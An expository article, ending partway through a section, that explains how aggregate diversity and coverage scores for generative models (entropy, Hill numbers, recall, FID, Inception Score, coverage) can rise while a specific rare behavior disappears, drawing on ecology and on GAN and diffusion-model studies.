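# How Aggregate Coverage Metrics Can Hide the Loss of Specific Behaviors

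## How a diversity score can rise while one behavior disappears

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images or other material. Repeating the same request usually produces different outputs, and researchers and developers want to know how varied those outputs are. An image generator that draws every doctor as the same man is less useful than any single picture would suggest.

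Researchers usually measure the variety of a model's outputs with one aggregate score, which they compare between models or between two versions of the same model. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 diversity measures, under more than 60 names, in 167 papers. For purely arithmetic reasons, an aggregate score can hold steady or rise while one particular kind of output disappears, even one that somebody badly wanted to keep.

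A *behavior* is a kind of output that someone can recognize and count, such as an object class in pictures, an opinion, or a way of solving a problem. (Technical papers usually call this a mode, and use "mode dropping" to mean that a model has stopped producing one.) A *target behavior* is one that someone specifically wants the model to keep, and it is often rare. The *reference distribution* is the share of each behavior in whatever the model's output is compared with, either real data or the output of an earlier version of the model.

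### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a language model the same open-ended question many thousands of times and sorts the answers into kinds. A is the standard answer. D is a minority opinion that 2% of people hold, and the developer wants the model to keep giving it. The numbers here are hypothetical and treated as exact, though in practice small shares are hard to estimate from samples.

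| Behavior | Reference | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 93% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| C | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| D (target) | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The update brought back C, which the old model never gave, and introduced E, which nobody in the reference gives. D has gone. The usual scores come out like this:

| Score | Reference | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
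| Number of behaviors (q = 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy, in nats | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Effective number, q = 1 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 2.81 |
| Simpson index (lower is more diverse) | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.435 |
| Effective number, q = 2 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| Recall | 100% | 97% | 98% |

Every one of them moves in the direction that normally counts as better.

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. It is the negative sum of each share p times its natural logarithm: H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, ln n, when a model splits its answers equally among n behaviors. The old model's entropy is 0.067 + 0.150 + 0.078, or about 0.30. Losing D removed 0.078, but the changes in the other four shares added 0.816, so the total more than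 tripled.

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed a different measure, the sum of the squared shares. This is the probability that two individuals drawn independently at random belong to the same group. Two answers from the old model match 86.8% of the time, and two from the new model match 43.5% of the time. Because a low value means high diversity, many authors report one minus the index, or one divided by it.

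Neither entropy nor the Simpson index behaves like a count, which makes both hard to read. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, compared a community of eight equally common species with a community of sixteen. Any biologist would call the larger one twice as diverse, yet with logarithms to base two its entropy is 4.0 against 3.0. Jost's remedy is to ask how many *equally common* species would give the same score. The answer is the effective number, or Hill number, and one formula covers the whole family:

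N(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much rare behaviors count. Orders below 1 favor rare behaviors, and orders above 1 favor common ones. At q = 0, every share above zero turns into 1, so N is the number of behaviors that appear. At q = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so N is taken as the formula's limit, which is e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy. By this measure, the old model is about as varied as a model that splits its answers evenly among 1.34 behaviors, and the new one corresponds to 2.81. At q = 2, N is one divided by the Simpson index, and the target behavior D hardly matters, since it contributed only 0.0004 to the old model's sum of 0.8678.

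Recall is different in kind because it needs a reference. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, define it for images as the chance that a randomly chosen real image lies within the support of the model's distribution, the support being everything the model has some probability of producing. With countable behaviors, recall is the share of reference probability that lies on behaviors the model still produces. That gives 90 + 5 + 2 = 97% for the old model and 90 + 5 + 3 = 98% for the new one. (For real images nobody knows the support, and researchers have to estimate recall from samples.)

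Recall is paired with precision, the share of the model's output that lies on behaviors found in the reference. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced the pair for distributions, arguing that a single value is not adequate for comparing generative models because it can't distinguish a model that drops modes from one that invents them. In the example, precision falls from 100% to 95%. The drop is a useful warning about E but is unrelated to D, so a developer who reads both numbers still has no sign that the minority opinion has disappeared.

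### Swapping the labels changes nothing

Entropy, the Simpson index and the effective numbers depend only on the list of shares, not on which behavior holds which share. If E's 5% in the new model went to D instead, the entropy would still be 1.03 and the effective numbers would still be 2.81 and 2.30, although D would have more than doubled from its old 2%. The developer's worst outcome therefore gets the same scores as one the developer might well welcome.

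Jost's paper gives a starker hypothetical example, in which Costa Rica has 50 equally common bird species and Indonesia has 50 different ones, also equally common. Each community has an effective number of 50 at every q. Jost used the example to warn against a popular similarity measure, which divides the average diversity index of the separate communities by the index of the two pooled. For these birds, the measure gives 0.85 with Shannon entropy and 0.99 with one minus the Simpson index, the latter making the communities look nearly identical. The same ratio computed from effective numbers is 0.50, the correct minimum for two communities that share no species. Converting to effective numbers corrects the comparison only because the calculation includes the pooled community, and pooling requires a record of which species is which.

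Reporting more orders of q recovers only part of the missing information. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting the effective number against q for all values, a curve they call the diversity profile. This curve is far more informative than one index. They also prove that two communities have the same profile only if they have the same set of shares, possibly in a different order. A reader can therefore tell from the complete profile that some behavior has 5% and another has 10%, but not which behaviors these are.

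The scores do fall when a behavior is lost and nothing else offsets it. If the old model had simply stopped giving D and moved that 2% to A, its entropy would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.20 and its q = 1 effective number from 1.34 to 1.22. A score can rise despite the loss when other things change at the same time, as they do in almost any retraining, and the gains outweigh the loss.

Leinster and Cobbold give an example from survey data on a coral reef at Roatán in the western Caribbean. Surveyors recorded three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996. But the remaining corals had become more even in abundance, and the effective number of species had risen by two to three at every order q from 1 upward, so someone tracking the reef's entropy would have reported an improvement. The earlier reef scored higher only at orders below roughly 0.3.

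### Recall weights each behavior by how common it is

Recall does use the labels, since it checks each behavior in the reference against the model's output. But it weights each behavior by its share of the reference, so losing D can lower recall by at most two points, however much the developer cares about D. Here the return of C added three points, which more than offset the loss.

Recall also weights each behavior by how often it occurs in the reference, but not by how often the model produces it. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) points out that a model gets perfect precision and recall if its support matches that of the real data, even when the two distributions place totally different densities on it. A model that gave D once in a million answers would get full credit for D. In principle, then, recall falls only when a behavior disappears completely, so a target behavior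 can become too rare to be useful long before the score changes.

If the old model's output replaces human answers as the reference, the old model has a recall of 100% by definition, and the new one gets 93 + 5 = 98%. The update that looked like a gain of one point is now a loss of two, because nothing the new model adds can offset what it dropped. A two-point loss is still small enough to put down to noise. The loss is clearer when behaviors are counted without weights, since only two of the old model's three behaviors survive, a retention of 67%.

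### Distinctions that the categories merge

Computing shares requires first deciding which outputs count as the same behavior. Suppose the developer groups C and D into one category, "minority opinions", with a reference share of 5%. The category's share is 2% in the old model and 10% in the new one. Recall is now 100% for both models, and the category appears to have grown fivefold, even though the new model no longer produces the opinion the developer wanted to protect. A full table of shares would expose a loss hidden by the label problem or the weighting problem, but it doesn't expose this one because it combines C and D.

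Many diversity scores for AI output use no categories. A neural network turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space, and the score depends on how the positions spread out. Such a score still merges different behaviors wherever the network places them close together, but the merging is harder to see. It can also make the reverse error and count different wordings of the same idea as diversity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the answers of different language models are, found that rewording the prompts raised a score of this type, and noted that the rise could reflect more varied vocabulary and sentence structure without any new ideas. For that reason it also reports an "effective number of ideas", which rose from 3.34 with the baseline prompt to 3.99 with the most favorable rewording.

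Biologists faced the same question with species. Leinster and Cobbold build similarity into the diversity formula. The user assigns each pair of species a similarity between 0 and 1, and a species adds less to the total when the community holds many others like it. This can reverse which community ranks as more diverse. In butterfly data from the Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy is more diverse than the understorey at orders up to about q = 5 if all six species of a subfamily count as wholly different. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. If species of the same genus count as half alike, the understorey is more diverse for q above about 1, even though one of the six species, *Prepona laertes*, does not occur there.

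They acknowledge that the similarity numbers are a choice. In their example, any two strains of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium* look nearly identical when whole genomes are compared, but differences appear when the comparison is limited to the stretch that determines how the immune system recognizes the parasite. A score based on the whole genome would therefore barely change if a strain that matters for immunity disappeared. The equivalent for a language model would be an embedding that captures topic and tone very well but puts two opposed opinions on the topic in nearly the same place.

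### Where the indices come from

Most of these formulas came to AI research from ecology. Simpson's letter to *Nature*, however, relates his index to an earlier "characteristic" from the statistician Yule's study of literary vocabulary. Yule's characteristic differs from Simpson's sample estimate only by a minor correction and a factor of 1,000. *Diversity and evenness* (Hill, 1973) showed that the species count, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index all lead to estimates of an effective number of species, but differ in how far they include or ignore rarer species. Jost's 2006 article argued for always converting these indices to effective numbers of species.

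AI researchers have followed this advice. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 language models write about 155 topics, split the responses into 70 million individual claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and computed the q = 1 effective number for each model and topic. They found that this number had risen substantially over three years, although every model remained below a baseline of ordinary web search results. The rise is good evidence that newer models make a wider range of claims, but it doesn't show whether they still make any particular claim. To find out whose knowledge the models reflected, the researchers had to make a separate comparison with Wikipedia, which showed that on country-specific topics the models followed the English version more than the local-language one.

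Long-term ecological surveys show that a stable species count can hide changes in which species are present. In *Assemblage time series reveal biodiversity change but not systematic loss*, Dornelas, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) collected 100 series of repeated surveys covering 35,613 species of mammals, birds, fish, invertebrates and plants. Local diversity did not show the decline they expected on any of the ten measures they tried. Between one survey and the next, the species count rose 629 times, fell 624 times and stayed the same 304 times. They then compared each year's list of species with the first year's using the Jaccard index, which is the number of species on both lists divided by the number on either. Similarity to the first year fell in 79 of the 100 series, at an average rate they translate into a turnover of about 10% of species per decade. Simulations of random arrivals and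 extinctions produced almost no such drift.

Hillebrand, Blasius and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity change is uncoupled from species richness trends*, separated the gains from the losses at 187 sites. At 113 of them the species count showed no significant trend, and at 165 the Simpson diversity index showed none. The flow of species underneath was large:

| Data set | Species arriving, share of annual count | Species lost, share of annual count | Average net change in count | Average exchange ratio |
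|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch coastal phytoplankton | 30.3% | 35.2% | −4.3 | just over 0.50 |
| Phytoplankton in Iowa lakes | 63.5% | 39.8% | +4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grasslands on six continents | 27.1% | 30.7% | −0.36 | 0.42 |

The exchange ratio in the last column is the number of species that arrived plus the number lost, divided by all species present at either time. It ranges from zero, when every species stayed and none arrived, to one, when all were replaced. In a University of Oldenburg article on the study, Hillebrand gave the extreme example that if all the tree species in a forest were replaced by the same number of grass species, the forest would be gone even though the species count had not changed.

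The ecological finding is disputed. Hillebrand and colleagues mention that critics attacked the earlier time-series surveys on technical grounds, and that another large analysis found falling local counts under intensive land use. Plankton also go through many generations a year, so the rates in the table have no obvious counterpart in AI models. Still, the studies show that large offsetting gains and losses occur in real data.

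In the A-to-E example, C and E arrived and D was lost. Five behaviors occur across the two models, so the exchange ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. This shows the change much more clearly than a count rising from 3 to 4, but the ratio is still an aggregate, and it would also be 0.6 if the update had removed B and kept D. Hillebrand and colleagues also offer a version that takes abundance into account. It comes to 0.22 here, and the loss of D accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of its numerator.

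## Image generators with good scores and missing classes

Image generators are a good place to look for such losses because people mostly agree on what a picture shows and software can label the objects in it. Much of the work between 2016 and 2019 concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

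A generator can fool the discriminator without drawing everything in the training data. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues explained in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) that the discriminator processes each image separately, so its feedback doesn't push the generator to vary its images. In the worst case, the generator produces the same image every time, which anyone would notice. It is much harder to notice when a generator draws convincing bedrooms but hardly ever puts a person in them, because each picture looks fine on its own.

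### What the two standard scores register

Salimans and colleagues also proposed the Inception Score, which for a few years was the most widely used measure of generated images. It relies on Inception, an image classifier that learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, the classifier gives a probability p(y|x) for every class y. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives p(y), the mix of classes in the model's output as a whole. The score is

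IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and E is the average over the generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted class varies from image to image.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x), the entropy of the overall class mix minus the average entropy of the classifier's prediction for a single image. The Inception Score is therefore closely related to the effective number of classes. If the classifier is certain about every image, the second term is zero and the score equals the q = 1 effective number, which is between 1 and 1,000.

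This makes it easy to work out how much a missing class lowers the score. A generator that drew all 1,000 classes equally often, and always recognizably, would score 1,000. If it stopped drawing balloons and drew the other 999 classes equally often, it would score 999, a drop of 0.1% that nobody would notice. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 real ImageNet photographs with two implementations of the classifier that were almost equally accurate, and the mean scores differed by 3.5%. The ideal generator would have to lose about 34 classes for its score to drop that much.

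The score also doesn't use real images, as Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) objected in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. A model gets the best result by drawing every class equally often, whatever the proportions in its training data. Variety within a class doesn't count. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) noted in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a model that can draw only one image per class can still get a perfect Inception Score. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) tested this on real data sets by keeping every class but reducing the number of distinct images in each. The Inception Score did not reflect the loss on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

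Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, as an improvement. It uses the same classifier but takes the numbers from one of its last internal layers, where each image becomes a long list of features. The FID compares the mean m and covariance C of these features for the generated images with the mean m_w and covariance C_w for the real ones:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^(1/2) )

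The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Heusel and colleagues computed the model's mean and covariance from 50,000 generated images. For practical reasons, they compared only these two statistics, so two sets of images that differ in other ways can still have an FID of zero.

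The FID compares generated images with reference data, so it can register a missing class. Lucic and colleagues removed whole classes from ten-class data sets and found the FID "extremely sensitive" to the loss. In the thinning experiment, it also responded to lost variety within classes. But each class in a ten-class data set is about a tenth of the data. If a class with share p disappears and the other classes grow in proportion to fill the gap, the mean moves by p/(1 − p) times the distance between that class and the overall average. The first term of the FID is the square of this shift. At the same distance, losing one of 1,000 equal classes therefore adds about 1/12,000 as much to that term as losing one of ten. The covariance term also shrinks, but it can shrink more slowly.

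The FID also responds to many things besides variety. Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises when they add noise, blur or black rectangles to the images. A new version of a model that produces sharper images but no longer draws one rare class can therefore get a lower (better) FID than the old version, and the score alone would not reveal which class is missing.

### What the bedroom and church generators left out

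In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tried to identify which objects were missing from generated images. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, assigning every pixel to one of 336 object classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They then compared the average area of each class in the two sets. Most of the generators they examined produced images of bedrooms or churches.

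Each model in the comparison had a different set of faults. WGAN-GP, an older bedroom generator, underrepresented beds, curtains and cushions. Progressive GAN drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in bedrooms, and too few people, cars and fences around churches. StyleGAN, the best of the three bedroom generators, got beds, curtains and cushions right but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

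A shortage of person pixels could mean that the generator draws people, but too badly for the segmentation network to recognize them. Such detection errors are a general problem for this kind of measurement. To check for them, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing a person or another under-represented object and looked for the closest image the generator could produce.

This search is hard. Progressive GAN has 15 layers, and earlier methods could not accurately recover even the images that the generator itself had made. Bau and colleagues therefore cut the generator in two and searched only for an input to the later layers, a method they call layer inversion. Every image the whole generator can produce is also one that the later layers can produce. It follows that if the later layers can't reproduce something, the whole generator can't either. The search had two steps:

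1. They trained a second network, one layer at a time, to run the generator backward. Given a photograph, it supplies a first guess at the signal that enters the later layers.
2. They adjusted that signal in small steps until the output matched the photograph as closely as possible.

The method was more than 99% accurate on images that came from the generator, so the search is unlikely to be the cause of a large mismatch on a real photograph. In the mismatches shown, the generator reproduces the church and the ground but omits the people, continuing the scene where a large human figure stood. It omits the parallel lines of a fence in the same way. Nothing is smeared or distorted, so a person looking through the output for bad pictures would find nothing wrong.

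Rarity alone doesn't explain the missing classes. Bau and colleagues note that the church generator left out people even though people were more common in the training photographs than some other classes, such as fountains. They suspect that generators leave out what is hard to draw. If so, difficulty as well as rarity can put a behavior at risk.

The method has limitations. Most of the 336 classes are absent from most images, so the published charts cover the most common ones, and the rarest objects are the least visible. Average area also combines how often an object appears with how large it is. The charts show that the generators drew too few people, which is a weaker finding than that they never drew any. The evidence for complete omissions comes from individual photographs.

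Bau and colleagues also offer a summary metric, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, which applies the FID formula to the pixel counts for the object classes. The bedroom models scored 428.4 (WGAN-GP), 85.2 (Progressive GAN) and 22.6 (StyleGAN), and two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other. This ranking agrees with the charts. But the metric combines the counts for all the named objects into one number, so a reader can't tell from StyleGAN's 22.6 that people and wardrobes were the problem.

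### Training a classifier on generated images

Bau and colleagues studied generators that produce images without being given a class. Many others are class-conditional, meaning that the user picks a class and the model draws an example of it. The user can always request a balloon from such a model, but its balloons may be a poor substitute for real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) devised a test for this in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained an ordinary classifier on the result, and tested it on real photographs. If the generator had captured the full variety of balloons, the classifier should recognize real balloons about as well as one trained on photographs.

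They tried this with BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, and with VQ-VAE-2, a model of a different type that compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of real test images for which the classifier's first answer is right. These are the main results at 256×256 pixels:

| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
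| Real photographs | 332 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.50 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.00 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.20 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| Real photographs after compression by VQ-VAE-2 | 204 | 8.69 | 69.90% |

Even at truncation 1.50, the setting that gave its highest classification accuracy, BigGAN-deep scored much better than VQ-VAE-2 on both standard measures. Yet classifiers trained on its images were 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained on VQ-VAE-2's. The result was similar at 128×128 pixels, where BigGAN-deep had a better FID than a third model, HAM (4.22 against 46.05), but lower classification accuracy (40.64% against 54.05%).

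A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images was less accurate on nearly every class than one trained on real images. Its accuracy was 0% on four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), meaning it misclassified all 50 ImageNet test photographs in each. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no class at 0% and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes. Ravuri and Vinyals write that these failures had not previously been identified in the literature.

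The average accuracy would not have revealed the failure on these four classes either. Balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas together make up 0.4% of the test, so recognizing every one of them would have raised the classifier's total only from 42.65% to 43.05%. The separate results for the 1,000 classes are the useful part of the test because they show which classes failed.

#### The truncation experiment

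The three BigGAN-deep rows in the table come from the same trained model. A GAN makes each image from random numbers, and truncation redraws any that are farther from zero than twice the truncation value. A low truncation value keeps the model close to its most typical images, which look better but resemble one another more.

At a truncation of 0.20, the Inception Score was 339, higher than for real photographs, but the classifier trained on these images was right only 5.11% of the time. The images were, if anything, clearer than at higher settings, so the likely cause is that they were too similar. Across all the truncation settings, the correlation between Inception Score and accuracy was −0.86, so of two settings, the one with the better Inception Score usually produced the worse training set.

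The FID rose to 20.75 in the extreme case, but it was less useful for detecting a moderate change. Lowering truncation from 1.50 to 1.00 improved the FID from 11.78 to 7.42, while the classifier's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A developer who tuned the model for FID would have picked the setting that produced worse training data. These accuracies are calculated over all classes together, so the experiment shows a general loss of variety but doesn't identify any class that disappeared.

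The last row of the table shows results for real photographs that Ravuri and Vinyals passed through VQ-VAE-2's compression and back. The reconstructed images looked nearly identical to the originals and were nearly as good for training, but their FID rose from 2.47 to 8.69, which is worse than BigGAN-deep's best. Some of VQ-VAE-2's poor FID therefore probably comes from faint traces that its decoder leaves on every image. These traces hardly matter for training, but they may be part of why BigGAN-deep had the better FID.

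#### What a score of zero means

Ravuri and Vinyals requested images of every class by name, so BigGAN-deep did produce images labeled "balloon". An accuracy of 0% means that training on these images did not enable the classifier to recognize real balloons. The images may have been distorted, so alike that the classifier learned the wrong cues, or pictures of something else. The test can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the images. The difference may not matter much to a user who needs balloons, but a distorted class and an absent one probably need different fixes.

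The test also needs labels, both to request the images and to check the classifier's answers. It would miss the loss of anything that didn't have its own class, such as balloons seen from below. A model that had memorized its training set would score as well as real photographs. Cost was a smaller obstacle, since one run took about ten hours and roughly $15 of rented computing in 2019.

Ravuri and Vinyals advise against computing the FID separately for each class because FID estimates from few images are strongly biased. A related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, avoids this bias but varies too much to be reliable with the roughly 1,000 training images that ImageNet has per class. A rare behavior would have even fewer examples.

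### Do diffusion models have the same problem?

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left, have since replaced the models described so far as the dominant kind of image generator. They cover their training data much better, but class-level audits from 2025 and 2026 still find uneven coverage across classes and, in some models, concepts that have almost disappeared.

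The closest successor to the work of Bau and colleagues is *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025). They took 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and gave the captions to four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then compared the generated images with the original photographs. Instead of a fixed list of objects, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an image's internal representation into many separate features (32,000 in this case), each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept.

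Each concept gets a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means it is equally strong in the real and generated images. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated. In all four models, the distribution was skewed toward suppression.

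All four models failed to produce solid white on documents, even when the caption asked for it, but only Kandinsky failed on pans. Discrepancies also tended to be larger for concepts that were rare in the real photographs. This pattern fits the worry about rare behaviors better than the people and fountains missing from the church generator's images do.

This is good evidence that text-to-image diffusion models can lose specific, nameable concepts. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because the main comparison doesn't relate the suppressed concepts to each model's FID. The four models are also old. Bohacek and colleagues caution that 10,000 images may not capture the rarest concepts and that the method can find only what its underlying vision model represents well.

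Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and on clothing, without captions or class labels, and used a classifier to compare how common each attribute was in the generated and real images. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, such as eyeglasses, the average difference was 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothing. For attributes on a sliding scale, such as smiling, it was 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothing. Part of this larger difference is due to the measurement, because many faces are close to the line between smiling and not smiling, so a slight shift moves many of them across it.

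These shifts are small, but they are averages, and an average difference of 0.71 points could hide a serious loss in an attribute that only 1% of faces have. The study also includes two cases where an aggregate score did not track the attributes. A BigGAN model scored about the same as the large diffusion model on a measure that combines quality, variety and novelty, yet its attribute frequencies were considerably further from the data. In a smaller diffusion model, the average attribute shift grew after 300,000 training steps while the same score barely changed, so the score alone gave no reason to stop training.

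Khilar (2026) examined EDM, a well-known diffusion model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*. When no class was specified, the model generated some classes too often and others too rarely. Gently steering it toward the right proportions corrected this without worsening the FID. Khilar also traced part of the imbalance to the sampler, the procedure that turns the trained network's predictions into a finished image. A coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled the imbalance compared with more careful sampling from the same network. So changing the sampler can make a class rarer without any retraining.

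Khilar's finding concerns proportions, and every CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data, so it is weak evidence about behaviors that make up 1% or less. A smaller experiment in *Beyond Real Data* (2025) provides similar evidence. Adding images from a class-conditional CIFAR-10 diffusion model to a classifier's training data affected some classes differently from others, though the per-class results were noisy. The paper recommends checking a generator's performance on each class or group as well as in aggregate.

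#### A better total is still a total

The largest comparison of variety in diffusion models, *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measures coverage of individual training images rather than classes. It introduced the Image Retrieval Score, which matches each generated image to the most similar training image and counts how many different training images are matched. Frequent repeats mean that the model draws on a small part of its training data. A formula from probability theory uses the number of repeats to estimate how much of that data the model would cover if it generated images indefinitely.

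The similarity measure makes even real photographs appear less varied than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues correct for this by dividing the model's result by the result for a separate set of real images. In their test on heart ultrasound videos, frames from 1,277 real test videos matched 1,159 different training videos, but the synthetic frames matched only 692. Their final estimate was that the model had learned 14.3% of the data.

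No model's Image Retrieval Score exceeded 77% on ImageNet. The score also distinguished models that had similar results on other measures. It rose from 46% to 77% between the smallest version of the EDM-2 model and the second largest, while FID improved from 3.79 to 2.92 and coverage rose only from 0.95 to 0.97.

Much of the shortfall in the 77% result may lie within classes, because the models were class-conditional and Dombrowski and colleagues requested the same number of images from every class. The result therefore doesn't mean that 230 classes are missing. It also depends on which vision network is used to measure similarity.

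In a separate check, they removed whole classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs, and the score fell almost linearly as they removed more. It therefore measures how much is missing better than the FID does. But removing any 200 classes should give about the same score, whether or not balloons are among them.

To test gender in a text-to-image model, they asked it for people in various jobs, and for "human" in general, without specifying a gender, and compared the results with a balanced set of men and women. The score was about 50% in every case, including "human", for which the model drew only women. The score would also have been about 50% if the model had drawn only men.

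## Recall and coverage scores, and what they miss

The FID combines the quality and variety of images in one score, so two models can get similar scores for different reasons. Since 2018 researchers have tried to build a separate score for variety that falls whenever a model stops producing part of its reference data. The newest versions track large losses well, but they are much worse at tracking the loss of a rare behavior, because it makes up only a small part of any total.

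### From clusters to neighborhoods

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) measured recall by sorting samples into clusters to estimate the model's support, the full range of what it can produce. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) listed as drawbacks that the clusters depended on how the algorithm started and that the result was a curve of values instead of one number.

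Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with nearest neighbors in 2019. Their version has three steps:

1. A neural network turns every real and every generated image into an embedding.
2. Each generated point gets a ball around it. The radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other generated points.
3. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one ball.

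With N real points x_i and generated points y_j, and with r_k for the distance to the k-th neighbor in the same set, the formula is

recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ x_i lies in the ball of radius r_k(y_j) around some y_j ]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is the same calculation with the real and generated points swapped. The balls are small where the model produces many similar images and large where it produces few, which is a sensible way to fill the gaps between samples.

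But the size of each ball depends on the model's own output. A single generated image far from all the others gets a very large ball, and every real image inside it counts as covered. Naeem and colleagues sorted StyleGAN's output into ordinary images and outliers, then added the outliers back. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, even though the added images were the most distorted ones. Recall also has no clear score for a perfect match. When they drew the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional distribution, recall was 0.67.

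Their replacement, coverage, puts the balls around the real points:

coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ the ball of radius r_k(x_i) around x_i contains some y_j ]

Adding the outliers raised coverage by less than 2%. (Density, its partner, replaces precision. It counts how many real balls each generated point falls into, divides by k and takes the average.) Naeem and colleagues also worked out what coverage a perfect model should expect with N real and M generated points:

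expected coverage = 1 − [ (N−1)(N−2)…(N−k) ] / [ (M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k) ]

For large samples of equal size, this approaches 1 − 1/2^k. The recommended k = 5 gives 0.969, close to the 0.97 scored by the two sets from the same distribution.

### A ten-point example

An example on a line shows how the two scores differ. Suppose ten real points form five pairs, at 0 and 0.5, 3 and 3.5, 8 and 8.5, 12 and 12.5, and 15 and 15.5. Each pair stands for one behavior. With k = 1, the ball around each real point has a radius of 0.5, the distance to its nearest neighbor.

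| Generated points | Behaviors produced | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 3.2, 12.2, 15.2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 15.2 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 15.1, 15.4 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the four points in the top row, each generated point is 3 away from its nearest neighbor. The balls cover −2.8 to 6.2 and 9.2 to 18.2, and only the real points at 8 and 8.5 lie outside them. Both scores are correctly 0.8.

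Deleting 3.2 and 12.2 leaves two generated points 15 apart, so the ball around each grows to a radius of 15, and together the two balls contain all ten real points. Recall is now perfect even though the model has lost half of what it could do. Coverage falls to 0.4 because the balls around the real points do not change, and six of them contain no generated points.

The bottom row has the same two behaviors but four generated points again. The points form two tight pairs, so each has a neighbor 0.3 away and the balls are small. Recall is 0.4, which agrees with coverage. So when behaviors vanish, whether recall rises or falls can depend on whether the sample shrinks or stays the same size and clusters more tightly.

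### Why recall rose in one experiment and fell in another

This explains how recall can rise while coverage falls. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) tested both scores on a diffusion model that generates brain scans. They discarded 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of 500 generated scans and compared the rest with 500 real ones, repeating the calculation at each of their embedding network's 12 layers. Recall went up at all 12 as the set shrank, though not always at every step. At the fourth layer, which they had chosen in advance for measuring coverage, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

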